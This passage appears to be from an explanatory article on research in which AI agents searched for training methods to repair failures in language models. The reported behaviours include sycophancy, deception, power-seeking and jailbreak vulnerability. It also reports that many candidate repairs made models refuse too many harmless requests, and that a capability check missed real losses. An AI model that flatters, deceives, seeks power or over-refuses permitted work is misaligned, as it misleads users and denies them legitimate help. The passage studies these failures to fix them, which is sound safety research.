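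For sycophancy, Chen and colleagues repeated the search with restrictions on what the agents could change. The table gives the percentage of the gap that the best method closed, overall and on two of the benchmarks. ELEPHANT tests social sycophancy, and the feedback test measures whether a user's stated opinion changes the model's feedback.

| What the agents could use | Overall | Feedback | ELEPHANT |
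|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning, public data only | 6.0 | 41.0 | 1.5 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning, free choice of data | 4.5 | 37.0 | 1.1 |
| The same, plus self-distillation | 18.7 | 61.9 | 12.9 |
| Any method | 26.4 | 67.7 | 33.3 |

Self-distillation trains the model to match the probabilities of a frozen copy of itself, rather than just to reproduce a text. Adding it helped far more than letting the agents choose the data. The best method steered the frozen copy away from sycophancy and then trained the model to imitate it. The agents had thus combined steering with self-distillation, which researchers often treat as competing techniques.

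The geometric mean exaggerates the contrast. Better data with ordinary fine-tuning got more than halfway to the best result on the feedback test, and failed overall mainly because of ELEPHANT. Each restriction was also tested only once, on one fault in one 2-billion-parameter model. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with the claim that a developer needs to change only the data.

### Did the best method vary between failures?

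Chen and colleagues ran the unrestricted search on ten failures, including hallucination, social bias, sycophancy and jailbreaks. The best methods reduced all ten, both on the benchmarks the agents had optimised for and on ones they had never seen. The gains varied widely. Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap for deception and 26.4% for sycophancy.

The agents settled on different methods for different objectives. For sycophancy, 98% of their proposals involved training the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. For power-seeking, 95% used preference training, mostly DPO. For jailbreaks, the agents combined safety fine-tuning with changes to the model's refusal direction.

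This doesn't prove that each failure needs its own method. Chen and colleagues attribute the pattern to the dominant literature on each failure, so the agents may have chosen what earlier papers recommended. The agents did switch from ordinary fine-tuning to preference training for jailbreaks and concealed uncertainty when the results favoured it. The target models also differed: Phi-4-mini for jailbreaks, Llama 3.2 3B for hallucination and Olmo 3 7B for social bias. A clean test would apply the best method for each failure to all the others, on the same model.

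The methods also had a lot in common. Across all 1,601 proposals, 74% used the model's own outputs as training data, and 63% included a term or extra data to keep the model close to its original behaviour, which puts the repair problem's preservation condition into practice. Preservation was imperfect, since instruction-following ability fell after all ten repairs, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. The repairs still passed the check for lost capability because it had too few test questions to detect drops smaller than about 11 to 13 points.

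Success on one test did not reliably predict success on others. When Chen and colleagues had agents optimise a single prompt-injection benchmark, the best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark. It closed only 2.0% of the gap on a second prompt-injection benchmark and widened it by 11.9% on a third. A repair for an attack should therefore be tested against several kinds of attack, whatever method it uses.

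The strongest evidence for a general method comes from attempts to repair ten failures at once. Twelve agents worked for a week on each of two larger models, GLM-4-32B and Qwen2.5-72B. An automated auditor held adversarial conversations with each repaired model and rated its behaviour from 1 to 10, where lower is safer. The average rating fell from 6.20 to 4.92 for GLM and from 6.54 to 4.30 for Qwen. About a third of the attempts on GLM and well over half of those on Qwen improved all ten ratings, so improving one did not require worsening another.

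The conflict was with helpfulness instead. On GLM, the best repair that passed every check scored 21.6 on the agents' overall measure. Another scored 48.0, but Chen and colleagues rejected it because it made the model refuse too many harmless requests. Of the 73 rejected repairs, 69 failed for this reason.

In a further run, Claude Sonnet 5 repaired an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 and could change only the training data. With about 2,400 examples, the model reached an alignment score of 65% on this group of failures, seven points below the released version, which had received Anthropic's full alignment training.

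A judge can recognise the ten failures in the joint repairs of GLM and Qwen, such as deception, harmful advice and harassment, in a single conversation. The ten did not include unequal treatment of matched people, so a model that rejected one applicant and accepted another with the same CV could pass an audit for them. For faults visible in one conversation, a single training method with mixed data is a sensible place to start. Repairing unequal treatment also requires paired cases, both in the training data and in the tests.
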